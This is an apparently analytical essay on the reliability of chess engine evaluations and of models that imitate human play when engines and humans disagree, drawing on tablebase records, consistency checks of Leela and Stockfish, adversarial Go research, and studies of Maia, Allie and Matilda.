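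The group moved on to a harder case, two bishops against a queen, with about a hundred million positions after allowing for symmetry. They sent 13 grandmasters one of the longest wins and asked them to divide it into phases. Three replied, and all three asked the researchers to keep their comments private. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity had awed the grandmasters. That may be true, but the ten who didn't reply were busy people, so their silence is weak evidence about chess.

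According to ChessBase, Friedel showed Kasparov and his training team of four leading analysts two positions from the middle of a six-piece endgame win that takes about 200 moves. White needed eight exact moves to get from one position to the other, and any slip led to a draw. Friedel asked them only which position came first. After a few minutes they laughed and said it was impossible to tell.

Anyone with a plan should be able to say which of two positions is closer to its goal, but some of the best players in the world could not. However, the positions were only eight moves apart, about 4% of the length of the win. The team might have succeeded with positions 80 moves apart, which would have suggested that it had a rough plan without the details.

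The records have grown since. In 1991 Lewis Stiller found a win of 243 moves for rook and knight against two knights. A seven-piece table from 2012 contains a forced mate in 549, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*. Marc Bourzutschky examined the eight-piece endings without pawns and found nothing longer than 584, though some people had expected eight pieces to push the record past 1,000. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* describes a seven-piece position in which Black can hold out for 1,034 plies (half-moves). The tables have also become enormous. Lichess' *Op1* announces a set that covers only part of the eight-piece positions and fills 63 tebibytes, about 69 trillion bytes.

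Length alone doesn't show that an ending lacks concepts, since a long win could consist of one simple manoeuvre repeated many times. The inability of Kasparov's team to see any order in the positions is stronger evidence, but it shows only that nobody on the team had a suitable concept, not that none exists.

Jansen's work offers one reason to take the stronger claim seriously. He generated artificial games by connecting positions at random, so that no move could have a reason, and studied how many positions lay at each distance from the win. The statistical model that describes these games also fits queen against rook very well. But two games can share this pattern even if one has far more structure. In most of the queen ending, masters wasted only about a quarter as much as a player choosing at random among the winning moves, so they were clearly responding to real structure.

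Michie and Hayes-Michie hoped to overcome the barrier by having machines discover concepts in such domains and then teach them to experts. They report good progress on discovery, with programs by Stephen Muggleton that invent intermediate concepts from raw data, but only a test with people can show whether an expert could use those concepts at the board.

### The human window

Michie had a more general account of what makes a program's knowledge usable. People must be able to understand it, and they must be able to carry it out. Van Emden and Vellino apply this to four ways of programming queen against rook:

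| Program | Memory | Computation | Can people understand it? | Can people carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete table | Most | Least | No | Yes, by looking up each position |
| Rules that assign a move to each class of positions | Less | More | Yes, if the classes make sense | Yes |
| Rules that assign a short-term goal to each class, plus a short search | Little | Moderate | Yes | Yes |
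| The rules of chess, plus a search to the end of the game | Least | Most | Yes | No |

A person could look up moves in the complete table without learning why they work. At the other extreme, people can understand the rules of chess but can't calculate from them to the end of a long win. Michie used the term "human window" for the region in between, where people can both understand a method and carry it out.

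A complete table of chess positions would be vastly larger than a program that contains only the rules. A 1977 table for king and pawn against king has 98,304 entries. Chassy and Gobet think masters have memorised about that many opening moves, though those moves come in connected sequences. A table for queen against rook needs about 4 million entries. For the whole of chess, van Emden and Vellino use an estimate of $10^{50}$ legal positions and allow ten bytes for each, for a total of $10^{51}$ bytes. A program that contains only the rules needs about $10^4$ bytes of code, but it would take too long to run to be usable.

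Van Emden and Vellino also argue that the middle of this range is the cheapest for a computer. Adding a little memory to a slow program saves a lot of computation, and adding a little computation to a large table makes it much smaller, but each further addition saves less. They conclude that the best compromise lies away from the extremes and that concepts save money. However, they reason from the general shape of the two curves and give no measured costs for the programs in the middle. They also concede that even the cheapest real computer can hold the whole queen-and-rook table. And a set of 50,000 rules might be an efficient compromise for a computer even though no person could learn it. Computer prices are therefore poor evidence about the human window, which depends on what people can remember and work out at the board.

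Michie's reasons for wanting such programs went beyond chess. In the 1970s the Hoogovens steel company put a rolling mill under computer control and kept its human operators as supervisors. They couldn't make sense of what the system was doing, so they first intervened when it was working properly and later failed to intervene when it wasn't.

### Giving up the shortest win

Short-term goals are the most promising way to bring a win within the human window, because they reduce the calculation required. A win that takes 15 moves, with three plausible replies to each, requires the player to check more than 14 million lines. If the same win divides into five stages of three moves, each with a goal that the player can recognise on the board, each stage has $3^3 = 27$ lines, for a total of 135. This works only if reaching each goal always makes the next one attainable, and choosing such goals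 takes knowledge of the ending.

*Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases* (Sadikov and Bratko, 2006) proposes a way to find such stages automatically. The method starts from a complete table and divides the ending into parts in which play has different objectives. It learns a separate evaluation function for each part, which a minimax search uses to choose moves. Sadikov and Bratko apply the method to endings such as king and rook against king, and queen against rook. The resulting play is meant to resemble that of a human expert, who reaches each goal reliably but doesn't always take the fastest route.

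Guid, Možina, Sadikov and Bratko went further towards teaching by using the table for bishop and knight against a lone king to derive rules that a teacher can explain and a student can follow. This mate is notoriously awkward because White can force it only in a corner of the bishop's colour. The rules win reliably, though not by the shortest route. The longest of these wins takes 33 moves with perfect play, so a player with 50 moves available has at least 17 to spare.

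Jansen's figures help to explain why this trade works. In a typical winning position with queen against rook, White has 22 to 30 legal moves. Some 15 to 25 of them keep the win, and usually only one is the fastest. A strategy that insists on the fastest move has to reproduce all the irregularities in the table. A strategy that is content to win can ignore most of them. From a position $D$ moves from the win, with 50 moves available, it can waste an average of

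$$1 - \frac{D}{50}$$

moves per turn. From 31 moves away that is 0.38, which is exactly what Browne wasted in his second game. From 14 moves away it is 0.72, the average of the masters in Jansen's 24 games.

This changes how Browne's failure looks. Much of what he couldn't explain was the difference between a win in 18 moves and a win in 19, and a student has little reason to care about that difference. The repeating pattern that finished his second game is the sort of thing worth learning. Jansen's international master reached the same pattern after his reading, and it gave him one of the two human wins in the experiments. (In that game, a series of checks from Black had forced him to make the right moves until the pattern appeared.)

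When only one move wins, a player can't choose a less than optimal move and still win. ChessBase shows a six-piece position in which White must play the rook to h7, with mate to follow in 254 moves, because every other move allows a draw. The eight moves that Friedel showed to Kasparov's team were just as exact. A strategy that finds a good move most of the time will fail somewhere in such a sequence, because a single mistake gives up the win.

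A teachable strategy is easier to find when many moves win, but a single winning move can still follow from a simple, transferable concept. In king and pawn against king, often only one move wins, and beginners learn to find it through the opposition, the advantage a player gains when the two kings face each other with one square between them and the opponent has to move.

In a disagreement position, it makes sense to check how many moves keep the same result before looking for why the engine prefers its first choice. If the predicted human move also wins but takes three moves longer, the engine's preference may not be worth explaining. A tablebase gives the exact number of moves that keep the result. In a middlegame position, an engine can only estimate that number, and the error in its evaluations may be larger than the difference between the moves.

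## Errors and noise in the engine's verdict

Outside endgame tablebases, nobody can look up whether the engine's move is better than the human's. If the engine's evaluation is wrong, anyone looking for the strategic idea behind its move is trying to explain a mistake.

### Where the errors come from

Limited search is the most familiar source of error. An engine may choose a move because its search hasn't yet reached the reply that refutes it. A neural network can also have a blind spot, a kind of position it consistently misjudges. More search helps then only if it gets past those positions to ones the network judges correctly.

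Timing can add a random error. When several processor threads share a search, the results from one thread affect which moves the others skip, and the threads' relative speeds vary from run to run. The same engine can therefore give different answers to the same position on the same computer. Time limits can also change the answer, because a faster computer searches more positions before time runs out. For *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) had weakened versions of Stockfish play each other at 10 milliseconds a move. At the weakest setting, 1.1% of games ended in a draw on a shared server and 18.8% on a laptop. The researchers had also rewritten the program that ran the games, so the difference in processor speed may not be the only cause.

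Sometimes the evaluation is accurate but the choice of move means little, because several moves lead to the same result. In one drawn position from the study by Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero played g4. A grandmaster objected that many moves drew and that g4 was the worst of them in practice, since it gave up Black's chances of winning if White made a mistake. AlphaZero learned by playing itself, so it gives a difficult draw and an easy one the same evaluation.

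### Contradictions in Leela's evaluations

Although nobody knows the true value of most middlegame positions, some pairs of positions must have the same value, whatever it is. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used such pairs to look for errors in Leela Chess Zero. If Leela's evaluations of the two positions differ, at least one of them is wrong. They made four kinds of change:

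- **Turning or reflecting the board.** This makes no difference if there are no pawns and neither side can castle.
- **Swapping the colours.** White gets Black's position and Black gets White's, with everything else adjusted to match.
- **Playing a forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, the position is worth the same before and after it.
- **Playing the recommended move.** An engine's evaluation already assumes best play, so playing its own first choice should hardly change it.

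To limit random variation, Leela ran on one thread with several features that speed up the search switched off. It examined 400 positions in each search and evaluated the result on the same −1 to +1 scale as AlphaZero. A difference of 0.25 on this scale is substantial, equivalent to the difference between expected scores of 50% and 62.5%.

| Change | Positions tested | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
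|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board turned or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move played | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move played | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colours swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The first row isn't directly comparable with the others because it uses artificial positions and records the largest difference among several versions of each board. Small differences after a recommended move are normal, since the game is then one ply closer to its end.

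Large differences are rare, but some are serious. In a position from a master game, Leela recommended the rook move Re8 for Black and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After Re8, Leela put that chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate. If a human-imitating model had predicted almost any other move, the position would have looked like a promising disagreement, because the engine rated highly a move that people seemed to overlook.

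More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. Searching 3,200 positions instead of 400 cut the number of failures after recommended moves by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a difference counted as a failure. If that trend continued, cutting failures to a tenth would take between about 13 and 80 times as much search. But these were very light searches. At the speed Silver and colleagues reported for AlphaZero, 400 positions would take five milliseconds, so we can infer little from the table about an engine that has analysed a position overnight.

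Fluri and colleagues found contradictions in Stockfish too. When they swapped the colours, its evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 25% of positions. Its failure rates aren't directly comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish reports a certain win or loss on weaker evidence. But a comparison between two versions of Stockfish suggests that searching more positions makes its evaluations more consistent. The older version, with a hand-made evaluation function, needed about 4.1 million positions per search to play as well as the neural version did with 81,000. At those settings the older version was generally more consistent, but it lost that advantage when the researchers limited it to 81,000 positions as well.

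These checks can show that an evaluation is wrong, but an evaluation that passes may still be wrong, because the engine can make the same mistake in both positions.

More recently, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) applied similar checks to language models. The models' evaluations differed by more than 300 centipawns in between 13.0% and 40.9% of the pairs after a colour swap, a reflection or a change of format. This is weak evidence about engines, which evaluate positions in a completely different way. The study also compared the models' answers with Stockfish's at depth 12, but cautioned that Stockfish's evaluation at that depth is not an exact reference.

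### Opening advantages that disappear

Chess960 is chess with the pieces on each player's back row shuffled, which gives 960 possible starting positions. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (Barthelemy, 2025) evaluates all of them with Stockfish 17.1, a much newer version than the one Fluri and colleagues tested. Barthelemy ran it on a single thread, so the changes he found come from searching deeper, not from differences in timing.

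At depth 10, the three best starting positions for White scored +5.89, +3.41 and +2.19 pawns. None of them was in the top three at depth 20. The highest score in the set fell to about +1.16 at depth 15 and +0.81 at depth 30. An advantage of almost six pawns before the first move is implausible, and deeper search showed it was an error.

The position with the highest score at depth 30 was also unstable. This was position 333 in the standard numbering, and its score of +0.81 was four standard deviations above the average of +0.33. Barthelemy looked for an explanation in the principal variation and found a plan in which White brings a knight to b3, advances the f-pawn and puts a bishop on c5, gaining space and attacking the weak dark squares near Black's king, but he said the position needed more analysis. At depth 40, its score had fallen to about +0.5. If the average stayed the same, the position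 had lost roughly two thirds of its apparent lead over the average.

The plan may still be good. But it plausibly explained an advantage that was probably much smaller than it looked, so a convincing explanation of an engine's preference is weak evidence that the preference is correct.

Averages were much more stable than individual scores. The mean and spread across the 960 positions stayed about the same as the search depth changed, while the extremes changed a great deal. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) likewise found that a measure of tension over the course of Go games kept its overall shape when the engine searched ten times as much, with slight random variation at the lowest setting. A noisy engine can therefore be good enough for a study of thousands of positions but still mislead someone who picks out the position with the most extreme score.

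### A blind spot shared by Go engines

In Go, extra search and a second engine can both confirm a mistaken verdict. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, a leading open-source Go engine. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, called a cyclic group, and then captures the ring because KataGo doesn't recognise the danger in time. The method could succeed even when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move. One of the researchers learned it and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the programs with this weakness.

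KataGo's developers added cyclic positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained a new attacker that won 56% of its games against KataGo's network from May 2024, which ran 65,536 simulations per move. They also tried repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network, but cyclic attacks still worked. According to *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a network that mixes the two types defends better than one of the older type. These tests did not include the stronger networks that the KataGo project released in March and April 2026, so whether those networks have the same weakness is an open question.

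Amateurs easily learn to spot these cyclic groups. When a human and an engine disagree about one, the human move could well be better, even if every available engine rejected it.

### Why the largest gaps contain the largest errors

An evaluation gap can be large because the engine's move is much better or because an error happens to favour it, and the largest gaps usually reflect both. A researcher who keeps only the largest gaps from thousands of disagreement positions, assuming the engine is most likely to be right there, may therefore also be selecting for such errors.

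A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the observed gap $g$ is the true gap $t$ plus noise $e$. Both are normally distributed with mean zero and independent of each other, with standard deviations $s$ for the true gap and $n$ for the noise. The expected true gap is then

$$E[t \mid g] = g \cdot \frac{s^2}{s^2 + n^2}$$

As an illustration with invented numbers, let $s = 30$ and $n = 40$ centipawns, and let the observed gap be 100:

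$$100 \cdot \frac{900}{900 + 1600} = 36$$

In this example, the true gap averages only 36 centipawns, not 100, with a standard deviation of 24. The engine's move has a 93% chance of being better than the human move, but less than a 1% chance of being better by 100 centipawns or more.

The model assumes that the noise is equally large in every position, which is unlikely in chess. It also uses a normal distribution, which makes extreme values very rare, but engines occasionally make huge errors, as with Re8, and moves occasionally do win a queen. A very large gap could therefore deserve less trust than the formula gives it if huge errors are more common than huge gains, or more trust if they are less common.

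The model also assumes that both averages are zero, which probably makes it too optimistic. Under that assumption, the observed gap would be negative as often as positive, but it is almost never negative because the engine chooses whichever move looks best. Suppose a position has 20 equally good moves, and the engine's evaluation of each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 28 centipawns. (This gives the difference between any two moves a noise of about 40, as before.) On average, the move that looks best would appear about 53 centipawns better than an equally good human move.

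The opening study by Flick and colleagues shows the same effect in game results. They simulated 290 games for each of ten openings that all had the same chance of winning. The win rates of the best and worst openings typically differed by about 9 percentage points. In their real games, the first move 1.d3 looked weak, winning 40.0% of the time compared with 46.9% for the other nine moves. In new games the figures were 37.4% and 40.0%. That difference could easily be chance, though the true deficit could still be as large as the original one.

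They also estimated the fraction $s^2/(s^2+n^2)$, which they call ranking reliability, for their win rates. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.52 for White's first moves and from 0 to 0.17 for Black's replies. Someone with a set of disagreement positions could estimate this fraction by evaluating each gap twice. The correlation between the two evaluations equals the fraction if their errors are independent. But a blind spot produces the same error both times, which makes the evaluations look more reliable than they are.

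### Checking a verdict

The simplest remedy is to search the position again and use only the new evaluation. The original evaluation is biased upwards because the position was chosen for its size. In the invented example, new searches with independent errors would give an average gap of 36 centipawns. Researchers could also select positions by the average of four independent searches. In the example, this would halve the noise to 20 centipawns and raise the fraction from 0.36 to 0.69, but it would take four times as much computation.

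Getting independent errors from repeated searches is hard. A single-threaded engine with the same settings and an empty memory will repeat its first answer, so the new search has to differ in some way, for example by going deeper or by starting from the position with the colours swapped. Neither change removes a blind spot in the network. How a move's ranking changes with depth is also useful evidence, which a later section discusses.

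An unrelated engine may not have the same blind spot. Stockfish and Leela search and evaluate positions differently, so agreement between them is better evidence than agreement between two runs of either one. Because the two engines use different scales, it is safer to check whether both rank the first engine's move above the human move than to compare the sizes of their evaluation gaps. Separately developed engines can still make the same mistake, as the Go programs with the cyclic weakness did.

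Another option is to play games from the position after each move and compare the results. This tests whether an advantage leads to more points, but it takes many games. Flick and colleagues calculated that with 290 games for each of ten openings, the opening with the best results would truly be the best only about 44% of the time. Raising this to 80% would take about 5,000 games per opening. Both figures assume that the openings' true win rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 290 games, the best opening would still have one of the top three results 78% of the time, so a small sample is more useful for making a shortlist than for identifying the best opening.

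Comparing moves by playing out games is easier in a disagreement position because it usually involves only two moves. Even so, if one move wins 50% of games and the other 45%, it takes roughly 1,600 games with each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The results also depend on who plays the games. If the same engine plays both sides, it may never find the refutation it missed in its analysis.

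Tablebases remove the noise completely, but most middlegame positions where engines and humans disagree have far too many pieces for them. They can help with these positions only when the important lines quickly lead to a simple ending.

### How Schut and colleagues chose their puzzles

The positions that Schut and colleagues showed to grandmasters had to pass four filters:

1. **Accurate value.** AlphaZero played games against itself from the position, and the average result had to agree with its evaluation.
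2. **Difficult position.** The final AlphaZero network and an earlier version, 75 rating points weaker, had to prefer different moves before any search. This selected moves that AlphaZero had learned late in training.
3. **Non-trivial solution.** The researchers removed positions with a known theoretical solution, such as those in a tablebase.
4. **Stable result.** AlphaZero's prediction of a win, draw or loss had to stay the same throughout the lines shown to the grandmasters.

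The first and last filters guard against errors, and the first directly addresses confident but mistaken evaluations. But AlphaZero performed both checks on itself, so a blind spot in its evaluation could also affect its games. None of the filters required a different engine to agree.

The researchers did not require a large difference in value between AlphaZero's move and the alternatives, partly because AlphaZero's value estimates are noisy. Such a requirement would also have selected mostly tactical positions, where one move wins something immediately, and thrown out interesting strategic ones. A quiet regrouping such as Qc1 might be only slightly better than the alternatives on any given move, even if the idea behind it is valuable.

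Schut and colleagues did use differences in value at an earlier stage, when they searched AlphaZero's network for concepts. They compared its preferred line with lines that were at least 0.20 worse on the scale from −1 to +1, had clearly fewer visits in the search, or both. They explain that when two lines have similar values and visit counts, the choice between them may be arbitrary and not reflect any concept.

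The puzzles had no similar requirement, so some near-ties were included. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero played Rd1, while a grandmaster wanted to play Re1 or Ke1. The researchers acknowledge that many other moves were viable and that the puzzle therefore taught little. Yet the study scored grandmasters by whether they found AlphaZero's move, so an equally good alternative would count as wrong.

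## What a human-imitating model leaves out

A human-imitating model estimates how often players of a given rating would play a move, usually in a fast game. Players pass up good moves for many reasons, so a low probability for the engine's move doesn't prove that people lack the idea behind it, even if the move survives a deeper search and a check by a second engine. The model also makes its estimate without searching, although the players it imitates look ahead.

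### From nine networks to Maia-3

The original Maia was a set of nine networks, each trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band, with bands from 1100 to 1900. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* first tried a simpler approach, weakening Stockfish by limiting its search depth. These versions matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. The strongest of them was the best predictor even of fairly weak players, so a weakened engine is a poor model of how such people play. Each Maia network, by contrast, most accurately predicted the moves of players close to its own band.

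The nine networks were trained separately, so their predictions could vary erratically between neighbouring ratings. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with one network that takes both players' ratings as input and was trained on 169 million rapid games (8 to 15 minutes per player). The predicted probability of the best move rose at every step up in rating in about 1% of positions with the nine networks and 27% with Maia-2.

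Allie, which Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained on 91 million blitz games, treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats text as a sequence of words. It also predicts how long the player will think. Researchers have tried all these models, and Maia-3, on the same 884,049 positions from blitz games:

| Model | Year | Moves matched, without search |
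|---|---|---|
| Maia (the network nearest the player's rating) | 2020 | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 2024 | 52.0% |
| Allie | 2024 | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | 57.1% |

No model can predict human moves with close to 100% accuracy, because the same player may choose a different move in the same position on another day. Monroe and colleagues suspect that accuracy for weaker players has nearly reached its ceiling, at around 50%, because their play is simple but erratic. Strong players are more consistent but harder to model, so better models could still predict their moves much more accurately.

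Maia-3 predicts the moves of the very strongest players less accurately than those of players just below them. In rapid games, Carlson found that it matched 52.1% of moves at ratings of 900 to 1200, 61.2% at 2500 to 2800, and 58.0% above 2800. One likely reason is that Maia-3's training put everyone above 2600 into a single group, with no more data than an ordinary 100-point band. When Carlson raised the rating input of a smaller version of Maia-3 from 2600 to 3200 in one middlegame position, the probability of its top move fell from 65% to 27%, a larger change than the training data can support. Someone using the 3200 setting to predict elite play could mistake this drop for a fact about elite players.

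Data on elite players also need cleaning. In Carlson's raw samples of play rated above 3000, between 76% and 98% of the decisions came from declared engines or from accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. Carlson removed these accounts, leaving 105 human players in the test's top band.

### Why players leave a good move unplayed

A player has to think of a move before choosing it, so

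$$P(\text{played}) = P(\text{considered}) \times P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{considered})$$

A probability of 0.4% could mean that one player in 200 considers the move and 80% of those play it, or that 80% of players consider it and one in 200 of those plays it. The model estimates only the product of these two rates. In the first case, people may well lack an idea that would bring the move to mind. In the second, they know about the move and have some reason, good or bad, for not playing it.

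The grandmasters who worked with Schut and colleagues provide examples of both. In one position, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn to b4, right in front of its own king, to gain space and open lines. The grandmaster missed this plan and, on seeing it, called the advance "not natural". In another position, AlphaZero was behind in material and played the pawn move a4. The grandmaster considered a4 but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move to c5 and try to keep the extra material. AlphaZero treated the rook as misplaced on c5 and kept pushing the pawn. The grandmaster had found both the move and the critical reply, but judged the resulting position differently from AlphaZero.

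Lack of time is another reason. Zhang and colleagues note that players make most blitz moves in under five seconds. Gobet and Charness cite a rate of four moves of analysis a minute, which allows a third of a move in five seconds. Strong players surely take in more than that at a glance, but a blitz probability mainly reflects what players notice immediately. A player may suspect that a queen retreat is strong but capture a pawn instead, because there is no time to check the retreat.

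Players may also avoid a move on purpose. The grandmaster's objection to AlphaZero's drawing move 58...g4 comes down to simple arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after g4 the game is certain to be drawn, which is worth 0.5 points to Black. After another drawing move, White has a 10% chance of making a losing mistake and Black a 2% chance. Black's expected score is then

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.10 - 0.02) = 0.54$$

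A human who avoids g4 therefore has a good reason, and a low probability for it would be a sign of practical skill.

Researchers can look for such choices with models that take both players' ratings as input. If players avoid g4 because they hope for a mistake, they should be more willing to play it against stronger opponents, who make fewer. The opponent's rating does affect Maia-2's predictions, but not strongly. Tang and colleagues found that changing it changed the predicted move in at most 6% of positions, compared with up to 22% for the player's own rating.

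### When the model misses what players see

The most serious problem is that Maia-3 doesn't search. Suppose a natural-looking capture loses to a reply that a master would see after a few seconds' calculation. The model has learned from thousands of similar positions in which the capture was fine, so it gives the capture 62% and the correct queen retreat 0.4%, although most masters play the retreat. The engine and the masters agree, but the model's error makes the position look like a disagreement between the engine and people.

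Carlson's data show that this happens often. Carlson selected positions in which Stockfish rated Maia-3's top predicted move at least 100 centipawns below the best of the model's sixteen main candidates. Players rated above 2800 avoided the predicted move 69% of the time, and those above 3000 did so 83% of the time, compared with a baseline of 35%. But avoiding a mistake is easier than finding the best move, and players above 2800 played Stockfish's first choice in only about a third of these positions.

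When a disagreement position comes from a real game, the simplest precaution is to check which move the player made. One player's choice can't establish how likely people are to play a move, but if a strong player found the engine's move in a few seconds, that is good evidence that humans can grasp the idea.

### What happens when the model can search

The makers of the first Maia did try adding search. Ten simulations of Monte Carlo tree search per move lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, so they left search out. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, showed that the effect depends on the settings. Their search took both the move probabilities $P_a$ and the position values from Maia's own network. With a fixed number of simulations, such a search approximately chooses the move probabilities $\pi_a$ that maximise

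$$\sum_a \pi_a Q_a - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \pi)$$

The first term rewards moves that lead to good positions. The second is a penalty for departing from Maia's original probabilities, and its weight $\lambda$ grows with the exploration constant $c$. A large $c$ therefore keeps the search close to human habits, while a small one lets it follow the values. With 50 simulations per move, the accuracy was:

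| Rating of model and players | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |

Search helped the 1900 model most, and that model did best when the search gave more weight to the values. This fits the idea that stronger players look further ahead and respond to smaller differences. The poor results at $c = 0.5$ suggest that the earlier attempt failed because its search departed too far from human habits and found moves that people don't play.

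Allie's search also relies on what the network learned from human games. It runs an average of 50 simulations per move, with more in positions where it predicts that a person would think longer. Over the whole test set, this raised accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%, and it helped only at ratings of about 2300 and above. Playing strength improved much more. Against opponents rated around 2500, Allie performed at a level of 2136 without search, 2318 with 50 simulations for every move, and 2528 with the adaptive search. Some of that gain comes from playing less randomly, because a version that always played its top choice reached 2260 without search. Still, search can correct the few moves that decide games while barely changing average accuracy. Those moves are also the most likely to appear in a collection of disagreements, so a model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how far to trust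 it on them.

Carlson's program Matilda combines a model of human play with an engine's evaluations. A small network learns to adjust Maia-3's move probabilities using Stockfish's scores for the sixteen moves Maia-3 rates most likely. Carlson measures error as the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the move the player made. Matilda's error was lower than Maia-3's by about 0.5% for players rated 2500 to 2800, 4.3% at 2800 to 2900, 11.9% at 2900 to 3000, and 21.9% above 3000. In the top group, the share of moves predicted correctly rose from 61.1% to 68.2%.

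To isolate the engine's contribution, Carlson trained two smaller-scale versions that were identical except that one received no engine scores. The scores alone lowered the error by 2.3%, 5.1% and 9.6% in the three groups above 2800. The improvement appears suddenly at 2800, but between 2500 and 2800 Matilda had engine scores only for rapid games, which made up a small share of the data. The results therefore can't show that calculation starts to matter at 2800.

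Carlson concludes that the engine supplies the calculation that a model of human habits lacks. That is probably part of the explanation, but an engine scores a good move highly however the player found it, and a grandmaster may recognise the move instantly from a pattern that the network never learned. Matilda uses the 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3, which matched 58.8% of moves in rapid games at ratings of 2500 to 2800. The 79-million-parameter version matched 61.2% of the same moves. Neither version uses search, so some of what the smaller model was missing must be learnable without it.

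Results from Go are some evidence against another explanation, that strong players have memorised engine moves. Carlson repeated the experiment with KataGo and a network that imitates human Go players. Adding KataGo's search results lowered the prediction error by 1.8% for professional games from 2014–15, before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, and by 2.2% for games from 2025. The search results made almost no difference for amateurs, though the amateur positions received a different and less complete search.

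### What the skill setting changes inside Maia-3

If search helps to predict strong players, Maia-3 might partly make up for its absence by computing differently when its rating input is higher. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, tested this on the 23-million-parameter version. The network processes a position in eight successive layers, each with 16 attention heads, which are small units that pass information between squares. Litman removed the output of one head at a time and measured how much the network's raw score for a particular move changed. If $m_\ell$ is the total change from removing the heads in layer $\ell$ one by one, with the layers numbered 0 to 7, the average depth of the computation is

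$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell \, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

Litman raised the rating input from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100 and changed nothing else in the network. For moves that fork the king and queen, the average depth increased at every step. The total increase was 0.88 layers for knight forks and between 0.52 and 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks.

The setting therefore does more than add random mistakes to a fixed style of play. But a layer is a stage of processing, so a shift to later layers need not mean that the network looks more moves ahead, and several results count against that reading. Quiet moves also shifted to later layers, as did blunders, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even as the network gave the blunders lower probabilities. In chess puzzles, Litman compared the shift for the solution with the shift for the best other move. If later layers were following longer lines of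 play, the difference should have been larger for longer mates. It was 0.15 layers for a mate in one and 0.12 for a mate in three, a gap well within the uncertainty.

Litman's closer look at knight forks suggests a different explanation. One head in an early layer contributed about equally at every rating. Two heads in later layers contributed four to eight times as much at 2500 as at 700, and one seems to link squares a knight's move apart. This increase could simply reflect more specialised pattern recognition. Litman notes that it parallels the finding by van Opheusden and colleagues that people plan deeper as they gain experience, but this is only an analogy. Other researchers have found look-ahead inside Leela's network (discussed in a later section), but Litman's experiment did not test for it in Maia-3. Setting Maia-3 to 2500 therefore does not replace giving it a search.

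### A better comparison

A single low probability can't distinguish between these explanations. It would be more informative to change one condition at a time and track the probability of the engine's move.

| What changes | What happens to the engine's move | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Its probability rises steadily | Strong players already find it, through knowledge or calculation |
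| Rating | It stays near zero | People may lack the idea, but the move may also be too hard to calculate or unattractive in practice |
| Time per game, at the same rating | Its probability rises | Players need time to find or check it |
| Time per game, at the same rating | It stays near zero | Players don't think of it, misjudge it or avoid it on purpose |
| Search using human-trained values | Its probability rises | Calculation is enough, with ordinary human judgement of the resulting positions |
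| Search using engine values | It rises only with these values | Players would have to judge the resulting positions differently |

The last row is the most interesting for someone looking for new ideas. The grandmaster who rejected a4 had seen Black's reply, so they may have needed a different view of the rook on c5 rather than more calculation of the same kind.

Researchers have measured only parts of this table, and mostly as averages over ordinary positions. Tang and colleagues tracked how the probability Maia-2 assigns to the best move changes with rating. It rose at every step in 27% of positions. In about 22%, Maia-2 predicted a weaker move below some rating and the best move above it. However, Maia-2 treats all players above 2000 alike, so the probability could look flat even for a move that masters find and experts don't. Maia-3 extends the useful range to about 2600.

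There is less evidence on thinking time. Jacob and colleagues report that search improved predictions more in games with longer time limits. Matilda also improved on Maia-3 more in rapid games than in blitz (11.1% compared with 4.2% at ratings of 2800 to 2900). But Maia-3 learned only from blitz, so part of that difference may come from adapting it to a slower game. Comparing Maia-3 with Maia-2, which learned from rapid games, wouldn't isolate the effect of the time limit, because the models differ in many other ways. Zhang and colleagues point out that most online games are fast, so there is much less data on how people play when they have time to think.

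The published results on search measure how well a model predicts human moves overall. None of these studies tracks the engine's move across a set of positions where engine and human disagree, and the small searches they run on human-trained networks would be poorly suited to doing so. If all moves looked equally good, a move with a probability of 0.4% would not get its first visit until after more than 200 simulations, and Jacob and colleagues used 50. Its probability could stay at zero because the search never visited it. A fair test would search the engine's move and the predicted human move equally, then compare the human-trained network's values at the ends of the two sets of lines.

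## How a move's ranking changes with search depth

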